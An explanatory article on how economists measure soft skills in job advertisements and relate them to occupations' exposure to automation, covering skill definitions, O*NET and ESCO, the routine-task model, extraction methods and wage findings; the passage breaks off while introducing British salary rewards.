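# Soft skills in job advertisements and the exposure of occupations to automation

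## What soft skills are and what it means for a job to be exposed to automation

Soft skills are non-technical abilities that are useful in many different jobs, such as communication, teamwork and judgement. Employers ask for them in job advertisements, and since the 2010s economists have had enough machine-readable advertisements to count how often they do. Some economists have compared those counts with estimates of how easily machines could take over each occupation. They want to know whether occupations whose advertisements ask for soft skills more often are safer from automation.

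*AI meets labor market* (Colombo, Mercorio and Mezzanzanica, 2018) is a typical study of how soft skills relate to automation. The researchers used software to pick out the skills in about two million advertisements from Italian job sites in 2016 and 2017. For every occupation they then calculated a "skill degree", which is the share of all skill mentions in its advertisements that belong to one category. If 32% of the skills mentioned for an occupation are technical, its hard skill degree is 32%. They compared these shares with the probabilities of computerisation that Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne had estimated for American occupations. The conclusions such a comparison can support depend a good deal on how the researchers define "soft" and "automation", and neither word has a settled definition.

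### Soft and hard skills

Soft skills are useful across different jobs, while hard skills are technical abilities specific to a job, such as using a particular accounting program or machine. The official European term for soft skills is "transversal" skills. *A terminology on transversal skills and competences* (Hart, Noack and colleagues, 2021) defines these as learned and proven abilities that people commonly see as necessary or valuable in almost any kind of work, learning or life activity.

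The English term "soft skills" comes from the US Army. A Continental Army Command (CONARC) regulation on the design of training defined soft skills as job skills whose actions mainly affect "people and paper", with examples ranging from inspecting troops to designing bridges. The proceedings of CONARC's 1972 training conference in Texas show that this definition already existed by then (CONARC, 1973). *Reconciling Hard Skills and Soft Skills in a Common Framework* repeats the usual account, which is that the researcher Paul Whitmore first used the term at that conference.

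Whitmore found this too vague to use. He sent a questionnaire to 29 Army schools, and 35 staff from 21 of them rated 35 tasks in an officer's job. They rated each task on how much the officer works with a machine, how exactly one can specify the procedure, and how predictable the situation is. Most respondents saw no machine in map reading, which would make it a soft skill, but 79% thought the procedure explicit, which would make it a hard one.

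Whitmore and Fry (1974), in *Soft Skills*, defined soft skills as important job-related skills that involve little or no interaction with machines and that people apply in a quite general way. At the conference, Whitmore had also put it more bluntly, saying that we know a good deal about the parts of a job called hard skills and very little about those called soft skills. Most of the conference's working groups wanted to play down both terms or drop them.

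The Army definition poses a problem for studies of automation. If soft skills are defined as those that involve no machines, then a finding that soft-skilled jobs use few machines follows from the definition. Similarly, a test of whether soft skills resist automation is circular if it uses a score built on the assumption that they do.

Economists mostly approached soft skills differently. In *Hard Evidence on Soft Skills* (2012), James Heckman and Tim Kautz used the term for personality traits, goals, motivations and preferences that schools and employers value but achievement tests do not adequately capture. They argued that these traits help cause success in life and that well-designed programmes can improve them. Their definition makes conscientiousness a central soft skill, though an Army trainer would hardly have called it a skill.

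Most of what employers ask for under this heading falls into three kinds:

- Interpersonal skills are for dealing with other people. Communication and teamwork are examples.
- Thinking and judgement skills are for working out what to do. Problem-solving and decision-making are examples.
- Work attitudes are habits and dispositions that a person brings to the job, such as reliability and adaptability.

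Researchers choose which skills to count as soft, and their choice affects the numbers. Colombo and colleagues sort soft skills into five groups: thinking, social interaction, attitudes and values, language, and application of knowledge. Language makes up between 13% and 20% of soft-skill mentions in their data, depending on the broad occupational group. A researcher who leaves languages out will therefore report noticeably lower soft skill degrees from the same advertisements.

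### Skills, tasks and occupations

Most of the vocabulary for this research comes from two public databases, O*NET and ESCO. The US Department of Labor, which runs O*NET, says it describes more than 900 occupations with some 277 descriptors, using information from continuing surveys of workers and, for some jobs, from occupation experts. ESCO, the European Commission's database, lists 3,039 occupations and 13,939 skills in 28 languages. Colombo and colleagues used ESCO to standardize the names of the skills they found in advertisements, and the automation probabilities they took from Frey and Osborne are based on O*NET's job descriptions.

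Both databases change, which matters for comparisons over time. Colombo and colleagues took their five headings from the first version of ESCO. An expert group has since reworked them, and ESCO's *Transversal knowledge, skills and competences* now lists six main categories, 24 groups and 96 individual skills. The American O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that the ratings of "work styles", which are close to what economists call work attitudes, now come from a combination of AI and expert review for 891 occupations. Studies that use those ratings to measure how AI affects work therefore rely partly on an AI system's assessments of that work.

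The job of customer adviser in a bank shows how the terms fit together. The nearest European entry, which Open Risk Manual's *ISCO Occupation Group 3312.1 Bank Account Manager* reproduces, describes someone who advises prospective clients on suitable accounts, sets the accounts up and remains the client's main contact in the bank. The nearest American entry is O*NET OnLine's *Loan Officers*. "Loan officer" is an occupation, a label for many similar jobs in different banks. The entry lists 30 tasks, or pieces of work, such as meeting applicants, computing payment schedules and handling complaints. It also lists skills, which are what a person needs to do the tasks, including active listening, mathematics, and judgement and decision-making. A separate list of work styles includes integrity and dependability.

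A task can require several skills, each of which may also be used in other tasks. Handling a complaint, for example, takes listening, judgement and some patience, and a first interview with an applicant also takes listening. Employers automate tasks rather than skills. A bank buys a system that answers complaints or computes schedules. Job advertisements mostly list skills, so every study that links them to automation has to guess which skills go with which tasks.

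Suppose the bank installs software that computes payment schedules. The adviser stops computing them, so the bank needs less of the adviser's time for that task, an effect called substitution. Suppose the bank also buys a service that collects an applicant's credit history in seconds. The adviser can now judge whom to lend to with better information and assess more applicants in a day, so an hour of good judgement is worth more to the bank. This effect is called complementarity, which means that having more of one input raises the value of another. The credit service also substitutes for the adviser, who used to collect the histories.

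A task is exposed to a technology if the technology could do it or speed it up, whether or not any employer uses it that way. For example, if a computer program can explain the difference between two types of mortgage, that part of a bank adviser's job is exposed. A high exposure score doesn't predict whether the adviser will lose the job, keep it and work faster, or earn more.

Jobs within an occupation also differ more than a single database entry suggests. One bank may want a loan officer who can sell, while another may want one who checks paperwork carefully. Deming and Kahn (2017), in *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets*, examined nearly 45 million American advertisements for professional jobs and found that the skills employers request vary substantially even within narrowly defined occupations. O*NET has one profile for all loan officers and cannot show these differences,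 which is the main reason to read advertisements.

### Routine and non-routine work

The belief that soft skills protect a job from automation comes largely from a theory of what computers can do. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which ones a computer could perform. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to write them down as a program. They take the idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can drive through traffic or recognise a bad argument without being able to explain how.

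Crossing this distinction with the one between manual work and work with information or people gives four groups, each with its own prediction.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive tasks | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service (a bank teller's, for example). Prediction: computers substitute for workers. | Forming hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and selling, managing others. Prediction: computers strongly complement workers. |
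| Manual tasks | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Prediction: computers substitute for workers. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Prediction: little effect either way. |

The mathematical version is short. The economy produces output Q from two kinds of work:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Here R is labour in routine tasks, N is labour in non-routine tasks, C is computer capital, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine labour in production. R and C add together, so an employer can swap one for the other, and the wage for a unit of routine labour has to equal the price of a unit of computing. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so each unit of it becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper and more plentiful.

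With β = 0.5, halving the price of computing halves the routine wage and doubles the non-routine wage. Employers then use four times as much routine input per unit of non-routine input. Computers supply all the increase, because some routine workers move to non-routine tasks.

The formula is built on the assumption that computers complement non-routine work, so it cannot serve as evidence that they do. For evidence, Autor and colleagues used the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor, in which government examiners had rated occupations after observing workplaces. They combined the ratings with employment data from 1960 to 1998 and measured later years in percentiles of the 1960 task distribution. Between 1970 and 1998 the average for non-routine interactive work rose by 11.5 percentiles and the average for non-routine analytic work by 6.8, while the average for routine cognitive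 work fell by 8.7. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest, and they were small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s, before computers were common.

The examiners were describing jobs and had no theory of automation to defend, so this evidence is not circular. But it is narrower than later writers sometimes suppose. The rating used as a proxy for interactive work measured how far an occupation involves directing, controlling and planning activities, which is closer to management than to kindness or teamwork. The evidence also concerns only computers that follow explicit instructions.

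The distinction between routine and non-routine tasks also does not match the distinction between soft and hard skills. The theory treats a bank teller's work as routine and open to automation, although tellers deal with people all day, and it treats legal writing, a technical skill, as non-routine and safe. Autor and colleagues point out that cash machines took over many of the teller's functions even though they cannot make polite conversation while counting out money, because a machine can do a task without reproducing everything a person does. An advertisement that asks for a friendly manner therefore shows what a person needs in the job as the bank now organises it, but the bank may be able to reorganise the job so that nobody needs a friendly manner.

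### Why language models reopened the question

Autor and colleagues limited their claim to the technology of the time. They wrote that flexible problem-solving and complex communication did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston's 1999 remark that the language programs of the day failed on idioms, metaphors and ungrammatical sentences. In a footnote, they described neural networks, which learn patterns from data, as a technology still under development that had played little part in the computer revolution so far.

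A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large amount of text and can then read, write and converse. It learns patterns from examples, including many that no person has put into words, so nobody programs in the rules for calming an angry customer. Calming the customer is still a non-routine task in the 2003 sense, because its rules are still obscure. But the fact that nobody can write down a task's rules no longer generally implies that a machine cannot do it, and the case that soft skills are safe from automation had relied on that inference. Later accounts, such as David Deming's model of social skills as a means of trading tasks with colleagues, give other grounds for thinking soft skills are safe.

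Interpersonal work is especially exposed to this kind of machine because people do so much of it in language. In O*NET's survey, all of the loan officers said they use e-mail and the telephone every day, and 94% said they have face-to-face discussions daily. E-mail and telephone calls carry only text and speech, but face-to-face discussions also involve physical presence and a person whom the customer can hold to account. How much those matter is a separate question from whether a model can produce the right words.

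As of December 2026, the strongest AI models can hold long conversations and, as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of the bank adviser's day will count as safe on an automation score based on the assumption that machines can't persuade or advise, but many of the same hours will count as exposed on a score based on what language models can do. The request for good communication in the adviser's advertisement would then count towards safety on the first score and towards exposure on the second.

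## How soft skills are read out of job advertisements

Economists need numbers for each occupation, but employers write job advertisements in ordinary prose. To get those numbers, researchers collect advertisements, remove duplicates, assign each advertisement to an occupation, find the phrases that name skills, sort those phrases into categories and compute a measure. Mistakes at each step carry over into the next. Soft skills are particularly hard to identify because employers can ask for the same one in many ways. Unlike "Java", which is nearly always written the same way, "teamwork" may appear as "being able to work together".

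### Collecting advertisements and removing duplicates

Some researchers use advertisements that have already been collected. Deming and Kahn used data from Burning Glass Technologies, a company that gathered advertisements from nearly 40,000 job boards and company websites. Colombo and colleagues used Wollybi, a project that has copied vacancies from Italian job sites since February 2013. They ranked the sites by size, quality and how often they were updated, and they left out aggregators, which repost vacancies from other sites.

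The same vacancy often appears on several sites, and an international company may post one text in many countries. If researchers count every copy, they overcount that company's stock phrases. In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) studied LinkedIn advertisements for five data and AI jobs, collected on one day in April 2025. Removing duplicates cut their collection by 39%, from 34,010 advertisements to 20,644.

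They turned each advertisement into a list of word weights, in which a word weighs more if it is frequent in that advertisement and rare in the others. They then compared the lists in pairs on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. They treated any pair above 0.95 as copies, linked copies into groups and kept one advertisement from each group at random. If A is a copy of B and B is a copy of C, all three end up in the same group, even if A and C score 0.95 or lower when compared with each other.

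Software that removes duplicate advertisements can also delete separate vacancies, because they may share most of a recruiter's standard text. In *The Human Side of ML Engineering*, Azamnouri, Le and colleagues (2026) collected 500 advertisements for machine-learning jobs and 500 for software engineering. Their software looked for exact copies, then near-identical wording, then near-identical meaning. The researchers read the flagged pairs and kept those that were separate vacancies. Even so, the people who later labelled the advertisements found another 39 duplicates, about 4% of the collection.

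### Assigning an occupation

Job titles are not standardised, so a program has to work out which occupation an advertisement belongs to. Colombo and colleagues labelled about 1,000 advertisements with codes from ISCO, the international classification of occupations, and labour market experts checked the labels. The researchers then trained a support vector machine, an algorithm that learns the boundaries between categories from labelled examples, to give each advertisement exactly one code.

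They report an accuracy above 93% in assigning advertisements to occupations. If that rate held for all two million advertisements, up to 140,000 would have the wrong occupation. Confusing two kinds of bank clerk does little harm because their advertisements list similar skills, but labelling an advertisement for a sales manager as one for a sales assistant adds a request for leadership to an occupation that rarely needs it.

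To compare Italian advertisements with American automation scores, Colombo and colleagues also had to convert ISCO occupation codes to American SOC codes. The two systems do not match one to one, so when an American occupation corresponded to several ISCO occupations, they averaged those occupations' skill shares.

### Five ways to find skills in the text

Researchers have used five main methods to find skills and sort them.

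| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | A list of words for each category | Which categories an advertisement mentions | Misses requests in other words |
| Frequent phrases matched to ESCO | Advertisements and ESCO's skill names | Standard ESCO skills | Confuses similar spelling with similar meaning |
| Crowdsourced list | Advertisements marked by paid readers | A long list of soft-skill phrases | Applies one verdict to every use of a phrase |
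| Topic model | Advertisements alone | Groups of words that occur together | Finds fields of work more than skills |
| Trained tagger or language model | Marked examples or written instructions | Marked phrases, or a label for each advertisement | Often disagrees with people about where a phrase ends |

### Keyword lists

The Burning Glass software starts from a list of skills and searches each advertisement for them and their variants, so that "ability to work as a team" counts as teamwork. It found at least one listed requirement in 93% of the professional advertisements, and those had nine on average. This gave Deming and Kahn more than 10,000 different phrases, which they reduced to ten skills. Three of the ten come closest to soft skills:

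- Social: communication, teamwork, collaboration, negotiation, presentation.
- Cognitive: problem solving, research, analytical, critical thinking, math, statistics.
- Character: organized, detail-oriented, multi-tasking, time management, meeting deadlines, energetic.

Some of Deming and Kahn's skill categories roughly match interpersonal skills, thinking skills and work attitudes. However, these categories include statistics, which is a hard skill by most definitions, while customer service and people management, which are partly interpersonal, have categories of their own. Deming and Kahn also left out some phrases that were hard to place, such as "quick learner".

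The cognitive keywords were chosen to match the non-routine analytic tasks in Autor, Levy and Murnane's theory. Each social or cognitive phrase was also checked to confirm that it was more common in occupations that score highly on social or cognitive indices built from O*NET. This check removes misleading keywords, but it also ties the measure to O*NET. If a researcher compares these categories with an automation score that uses O*NET's ratings of social tasks, some of the agreement will come from the choice of keywords.

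A keyword list is easy to inspect and rerun, but its main fault is that it misses advertisements that ask for a skill in other words. To measure how many it misses, Azamnouri and colleagues had two people and a language model read each of the 500 machine-learning advertisements and vote on whether it asked for collaboration and for communication. They then searched the advertisements for set phrases such as "team player" and "communication skills". When the search flagged an advertisement, the readers' vote agreed with it about 99% of the time (its precision). But the search found only 78% of the advertisements that asked for collaboration and 73% of those that asked for communication (its recall). The advertisements it missed used wording such as "explain solutions to stakeholders".

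Part of this gap comes from the readers' rule of counting any job with a title such as "manager" or "leader" as asking for both skills. No list of communication phrases would find those jobs.

Keywords can also appear in the wrong sense. "Communication protocols" are rules for exchanging data between machines, and "collaborative filtering" is a technique for recommending products. Such errors were rare in this test. The precision figures imply that about five of the roughly 350 advertisements flagged for collaboration were flagged wrongly, as were three of the roughly 265 flagged for communication. An advertisement that mentions protocols may well ask for communication skills elsewhere, so it can be flagged correctly even if the keyword was matched in the wrong sense.

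Adding synonyms raises recall but introduces new errors. *Skill requirements in job advertisements* (Ao, Horvath and colleagues, 2022) applied Deming and Kahn's categories to more than a million British advertisements, using keyword lists that were expanded by software and then edited by hand. The final list for "social" still contained "quislingism", a synonym for collaborating with an enemy, which is harmless because no employer asks for it. But the list for "character" contained "engineer", which the software had offered as a synonym for "organise". A plain search with that list would wrongly count every advertisement for an engineer as requiring an organised character.

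### Frequent phrases matched to ESCO

Colombo and colleagues took their phrases from the advertisements rather than from a list written in advance. Their program counted how many advertisements contained each n-gram (a run of n consecutive words) and compiled a list of phrases that might name skills. It removed stock phrases such as "ideal candidate" and was meant to distinguish "design" as a skill from other uses of the word.

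The program then compared each phrase with the names of skills in ESCO, using three measures of text similarity. One, the Levenshtein distance, is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. Changing "team work" to "teamwork" takes one deletion, so the distance is 1. Experts checked the matches.

The method identified more than 1,000 different skills, compared with 35 in O*NET's survey. It can also find skills that nobody listed in advance, and researchers can search old advertisements for them.

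Comparing spelling works best for skills with fixed names. It can miss that "getting on with colleagues" means much the same as "teamwork", because the two phrases share few letters. ESCO's own names can also mislead. Veys, Gasco and Decorte (2026), in *Grading the Unannotated*, point out that the ESCO skill "guide staff" sounds like general people management, but its description concerns teams that deal with rules about grants. The description of "apply conflict management" concerns problem gambling. A program that compares only names could match a request for a tactful negotiator to the gambling entry, and the request might then count as a job-specific, hard skill.

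Newer programs compare sentences by meaning, using a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar embeddings. SkillMatch, the program described in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), picks out the sentences that state a skill and then finds the ESCO skills with the closest embeddings. To help it recognise employers' wording, its developers added sentences from real advertisements to ESCO's own descriptions. In 213,000 advertisements, it classed 2.78 million of 5.34 million sentences as stating a skill.

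Matching by meaning also misses some soft skills. Veys and colleagues ran a competition to rank ESCO's skills by how well they fit sentences taken mostly from job advertisements. For the test data, they used embeddings to shortlist 2,000 skills for each sentence. The shortlists missed only 3.4% of the skills that people had marked as correct. About a quarter of those misses were general skills such as communication and working independently, for which ESCO has several nearly identical entries.

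The competition received 154 valid submissions. The best scored well above the strongest efficient program available before the competition, but every submitted system whose size the organisers could determine was at least 42 times as large as the trained programs it beat. Veys and colleagues concluded that matching by meaning was still unsolved.

### Crowdsourced lists

Another way to build a list of soft skills is to pay many people to read advertisements. Vu and Oppenlaender mention a project that combined this kind of crowdsourcing with text mining. Online workers read 1,650 advertisements from an Armenian job portal that lists requirements in a separate field. At least three workers read each advertisement and copied out the shortest phrase that named each soft skill. After cleaning, 948 phrases remained.

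Many of these phrases can describe the employer as easily as the candidate. An advertisement may mention an "independent business", or ask a carer to help people stay independent at home, without wanting an independent employee. The researchers took the 582 phrases of up to three words and drew ten examples of each from real advertisements, with 25 words of context on either side. Workers then judged whether each example referred to the candidate, to the company or to something else. From their answers, the researchers calculated a confidence score for each phrase s:

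Conf(s) = total trust of the workers who answered "candidate" ÷ total trust of all the workers who judged s

A worker's trust is their accuracy on test questions. Suppose three workers with trusts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 judge a phrase, and only the first two answer "candidate". The score is 1.7 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.71. The researchers kept phrases that scored at least 0.7, so this one would just pass.

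This step removed 40% of the single-word phrases but only 8% of the three-word ones, so longer phrases are much safer to search for. The researchers then grouped phrases with similar meanings into 190 clusters and searched 245,000 British advertisements for them. They kept "skills" in "communication skills" because "communication" alone would also match "communication technologies". They found at least one soft skill in 78% of the advertisements.

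Each phrase has a single confidence score, so a phrase that passes with a score of 0.7 counts as a request to the candidate every time it appears, although roughly three in ten of its uses may describe something else. The search also finds only wording similar to what the workers copied from the Armenian portal.

### Topic models

A topic model doesn't need a list. Ao and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, which treats each advertisement as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words with different probabilities. The algorithm looks for the topics that best account for which words appear together. It gives each advertisement a weight for every topic, and the weights add up to 1, so an advertisement might be 0.6 accounting, 0.3 management and 0.1 sales. The researchers chose 24 topics because that number gave the most coherent groups of words.

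Ao and colleagues judged each method by how much of the variation in advertised pay it explained. The topic model explained 48%, and still 46% when they cut it to ten topics. The three keyword-based methods explained between 20% and 23%. The researchers concluded that the topic model was better at recovering skill requirements.

This conclusion is doubtful for soft skills. Many of the topics are fields of work, such as accounting, education and health services. Pay differs between fields for many reasons besides skill, and the comparison did not hold the field or occupation constant. A model that only identified which advertisements were for accountants would also do well on this test.

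Soft skills are also the least likely to form a topic, because they turn up in every field. Before fitting the model, Ao and colleagues removed words that appeared in more than 60% of advertisements, which would have excluded "team" if it was that common. They acknowledge that some topics overlap and are hard to interpret as skills.

### Trained taggers and language models

A tagger labels each word in a sentence as the beginning of a skill phrase, the inside of one, or neither. It learns from sentences that people have marked. Annotators for *SkillSpan* (Zhang, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) marked more than 12,500 phrases in 391 English-language advertisements. They separated "knowledge", such as Java or supply chains, from "skills", which were mostly soft.

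Researchers usually score taggers with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. Vu and Oppenlaender quote an F1 of 57.7 for the original SkillSpan tagger and 64.8 for a later one that other researchers built from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. In *Job Skill Extraction via LLM-Centric Multi-Module Framework*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model. Their system looks up similar marked sentences and ESCO definitions before it tags a sentence. It scored 54.6 on the SkillSpan data and 61.2 on a data set of only soft skills.

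Those scores count an answer as correct only if the tagger marks exactly the same words as the annotator. If the annotator marks "strong written communication" and the tagger marks "written communication", the answer is wrong. Under a more relaxed rule, the same system scored 76.3 on SkillSpan and 80.2 on the soft-skill set. The relaxed scores are the better guide for this kind of research, because most errors about where a phrase begins do not matter when counting requests for communication. Both language models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the strongest current models may do better.

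The best evidence that soft skills are harder to tag is disagreement between human annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement was 3–5% higher for knowledge than for skills, which tend to be longer phrases. Their "skills" include some technical ones, so the comparison only partly separates soft skills from hard ones. Still, it suggests that the correct tags are less certain for soft skills, which limits how well any tagger can score.

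The results for machines are mixed. Li and colleagues' system scored higher on the soft-skill set than on SkillSpan in their main comparison, but in a second test that scored whole skills, it reached only 0.32 out of 1 on the soft-skill set and 0.54 on SkillSpan. The soft-skill set may also be unusually easy in one respect, because its creators selected passages that contained a soft skill from a fixed list.

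Language models can also work from written instructions, with no further training. Vu and Oppenlaender first tried the SkillSpan tagger, but it often returned whole phrases in which the particular skill was hard to identify. They then instructed a language model to act as an expert and list soft skills, hard skills and qualifications. An algorithm grouped the soft skills into eight clusters by meaning, and the researchers named each cluster after its most common members. The most common member of "Leadership & Independence" was "analytical skills", a thinking skill, so a phrase can be extracted correctly and still be put in the wrong category.

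Azamnouri and colleagues had language models judge whole advertisements alongside their two human readers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the machine-learning advertisements, kappa between the two readers was 0.98 for collaboration and 0.92 for communication. Kappa between the models and each reader was between 0.75 and 0.81.

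The researchers rewrote the models' instructions several times to reach this level of agreement with the human labelers. Early on, the models sometimes cited phrases that were not in the advertisement, or treated evidence of teamwork as evidence of communication. The researchers had to specify that "we are a small team of engineers" describes the workplace and is not a requirement for the candidate. The human labelers also changed some of their labels after reading the models' reasons, so the final agreement figures do not compare fully independent labels.

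### Flags, counts and skill degrees

Once the phrases are in categories, researchers use one of three measures:

- Flag = 1 if an advertisement contains at least one phrase from the category, and 0 if it contains none.
- Count = the number of phrases from the category in the advertisement.
- Skill degree = the category's mentions ÷ all skill mentions × 100%, across an occupation's advertisements.

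Deming and Kahn use flags. Colombo and colleagues use skill degrees when they compare occupations and counts when they compare individual advertisements.

Suppose a bank advertises for a customer adviser with skills in communication, teamwork, problem-solving and time management. It also asks for knowledge of mortgages, credit analysis, lending law, bookkeeping, Excel and a customer database. Four of these ten skill mentions are soft. The bank then adds three more software tools to the advertisement and changes nothing else.

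| Measure of soft skills | Original advertisement | With three more software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 1 | 1 |
| Count | 4 | 4 |
| Skill degree | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% | 4 ÷ 13 = 31% |

The soft skill degree falls by nine percentage points although the bank wants the same soft skills as before. An occupation can therefore have a low soft skill degree either because its employers care little about soft skills or because they list a lot of software. If employers list more software in their advertisements over the years, the soft skill degree will fall even if they ask for just as much teamwork.

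Errors in the earlier steps also change the result. If the advertisement opens with "join our friendly team" and the program counts "team" as another soft skill, the original degree becomes 5 ÷ 11, or 45%.

The other two measures have their own faults. A flag gives the same value to an advertisement that mentions teamwork once and one that lists ten interpersonal skills. A count tends to be higher in longer advertisements, so employers who write more can appear to demand more soft skills. The count also depends on whether the researcher counts a repeated phrase once or every time.

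Ao and colleagues avoid the problem with software by measuring "skill intensity", the share of a category's keywords that appear in the advertisement at least once. The bank's advertisement contains two of Deming and Kahn's five social keywords, so its social intensity is 40% no matter how many software programs the bank adds. But the result depends on the length of the keyword list. "Writing" has only one keyword in Deming and Kahn's scheme, so a single mention would raise its intensity from 0 to 100%.

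Skill degrees also give more weight to advertisements that mention more skills. Suppose a second bank's advertisement mentions only two skills, one of them soft. The two advertisements together have 5 soft mentions out of 12, a degree of 42%, whereas the average of their separate degrees, 40% and 50%, is 45%.

The soft and hard skill degrees of an occupation add up to 100%, so if occupations with a higher soft skill degree have lower automation scores, those with a higher hard skill degree must have higher scores. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the skill degree alone whether soft skills protect jobs or hard skills expose them. Counts of soft and hard skills can vary independently, so a researcher can examine both in the same analysis.

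## What employers ask for and how far the wording can be trusted

Employers ask for soft skills in a large minority of advertisements for professional jobs. Deming and Kahn searched nearly 45 million American advertisements from 2010 to 2015 and found at least one cognitive keyword, such as "problem solving", in 37% of them and at least one social keyword, such as "teamwork", in 36%. Character keywords, such as "time management", appeared in 30%, slightly fewer than the 32% that named a programming language or other specialised software.

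Advertisements that ask for cognitive skills are more likely to ask for social skills too. 21% of the advertisements asked for both, compared with the roughly 13% expected if the two requests were independent. Deming and Kahn put the share at a "quarter" in their text, but that figure matches a smaller sample of identifiable firms that posted at least ten advertisements.

The table gives the share of advertisements with at least one keyword of each kind for some of the occupations they list.

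| Occupation | Cognitive | Social | Character | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysts | 88% | 45% | 44% | 9% |
| Management analysts | 83% | 47% | 41% | 14% |
| Computer programmers | 42% | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| Sales managers | 33% | 49% | 39% | 70% |
| Loan officers | 32% | 42% | 36% | 41% |
| Lawyers | 31% | 29% | 21% | 7% |
| Registered nurses | 19% | 25% | 15% | 38% |
| All professional occupations | 37% | 36% | 30% | 20% |

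The figures for analysts and sales managers are about what one would expect from the work, but others look odd. Employers asked for social skills more often in advertisements for programmers than in those for nurses, and fewer than a third of the advertisements for lawyers mention any thinking skill. The 38% figure for customer service among nurses is probably due in large part to the keyword list, which includes "patient" as a customer-service word.

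### Higher pay where employers want thinking and social skills together

Only 13% of the professional advertisements state a wage, so Deming and Kahn could not compare pay between individual advertisements. Instead they took average wages from a government survey for each occupation in each metropolitan area. This gave them 56,611 combinations, such as loan officers in San Diego. They then estimated an equation of this form:

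log(wage) = a + b₁ × Cognitive + b₂ × Social + b₃ × Both + controls

"Cognitive" and "Social" are the shares of advertisements for that occupation in that area that ask for each kind of skill, and "Both" is the share that ask for both. An advertisement that asks for both counts in all three shares, so the associated pay difference is b₁ + b₂ + b₃.

Deming and Kahn first left out the "Both" term. With education, experience and the other eight skills held constant, pay was 4.3% higher where the share of advertisements asking for social skills was ten percentage points higher, and 1.1% higher for the same difference in cognitive skills. These figures compare all occupations and all cities with one another. They then compared each detailed occupation only with itself in other cities, and allowed for industry and for each city's general level of pay. The figures fell to 0.5% for social skills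 and 0.8% for cognitive skills, so nearly nine-tenths of the first association between social skills and pay came from differences between occupations, industries and cities.

With the "Both" term included, most of the remaining pay difference is associated with advertisements that ask for both kinds of skill. The next table, calculated from Deming and Kahn's coefficients, shows how average pay differs when ten more advertisements in every hundred ask for the skills named rather than for neither kind.

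| What the comparison holds constant | Cognitive only | Social only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education, experience and the other eight skills | −4.0% | −0.9% | +8.5% |
| The same, plus occupation group, industry and the city's population | +1.8% | +2.4% | +5.9% |
| The same, but with detailed occupation and everything common to a city | +0.5% | +0.2% (not distinguishable from zero) | +1.4% |

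In the strictest comparison, the extra pay associated with asking for both cognitive and social skills is about twice the sum of the extra pay associated with each separately. Economists call this complementarity between cognitive and social skills. It differs from complementarity between social skills and computers, which is the kind relevant to the automation debate. Deming and Kahn suggest that firms asking for both skills may make better use of modern technology, but they had no data on which technology any firm used.

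Deming and Kahn give the example of computer programmers, who earned about 25% more an hour in Washington, DC than in the Manchester-Nashua area of New Hampshire. Employers asked for social skills in 35% of the Washington advertisements and 21% of the New Hampshire ones. Deming and Kahn hypothesize that the Washington jobs involve more complex work, such as planning with clients or overseeing colleagues. This is plausible, but the example makes the effect look much larger than their estimates do. A 14-point gap in requests for social skills corresponds to about 6% more pay in their loosest estimate and less than 1% in their strictest. Most of the 25% must have other causes, and they mention that Washington is more expensive and has more educated workers.

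More successful firms also ask for these skills more often. If the share of a firm's advertisements that mentioned social skills was 20 percentage points higher, the firm was about three percentage points more likely to be listed on a stock exchange. On average, 30% of firms were listed. Among listed firms, those that asked for more cognitive or social skills tended to have higher revenue per worker.

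Italian data give a similar result for pay. In *Demand for Skills and Wage Inequality*, Grasso and Tatsiramos (2025) sorted the skills in Italian advertisements from 2014 to 2019 into Deming and Kahn's ten categories. Close to 80% of the advertisements stated some skill. Of those, 43% asked for cognitive skills, 47% for social skills and 27% for both. They compared these shares with social security records of earnings by province, sector and occupation. Where the share asking for both was ten percentage points higher, pay was about 1.6% higher. A higher share asking only for social skills was still associated with some extra pay, but the share asking only for cognitive skills had no significant association with pay.

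The two sources behind the Italian data could be matched only by the broadest occupational groups, about ten for the whole economy. Part of the Italian premium may therefore reflect a different mix of jobs within those groups, an explanation that Deming and Kahn's strictest comparison rules out in their own results.

The Italian records have the advantage of following people from one employer to the next, which lets Grasso and Tatsiramos split pay into a firm's part and a worker's part. The firm's part is the difference in pay that everyone who moves between two firms experiences, and the worker's part is how much more or less a person earns than colleagues wherever they work. In markets where employers more often asked for both skills, the workers' part was higher and the firms' part was lower. The firms' part was higher in markets where employers asked for one skill without the other. Grasso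 and Tatsiramos suggest that high-paying firms have complex structures with many specialists, while less productive firms employ a few generalists.

The reward for working with others may also have grown. *What Skills Pay More?* (Josten, Krause and colleagues, 2024) compared two periods of job postings for professional workers and found that a group of skills labelled "collaborative leader" became significant over time.

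### Lower pay where employers want politeness and punctuality

British advertisements seem at first to contradict all this. The researchers who crowdsourced a list of soft skills searched for them in 245,000 advertisements and also had the salary for each job. Advertisements in the lowest of four salary groups mentioned 3.52 soft skills on average, compared with 2.97 in the highest.

To see which skills went with higher or lower pay, they compared advertisements with the same job title in the same field. For each title they calculated a reward:

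Reward = (average salary with the skill − average salary without it) ÷ average salary without it × 100%

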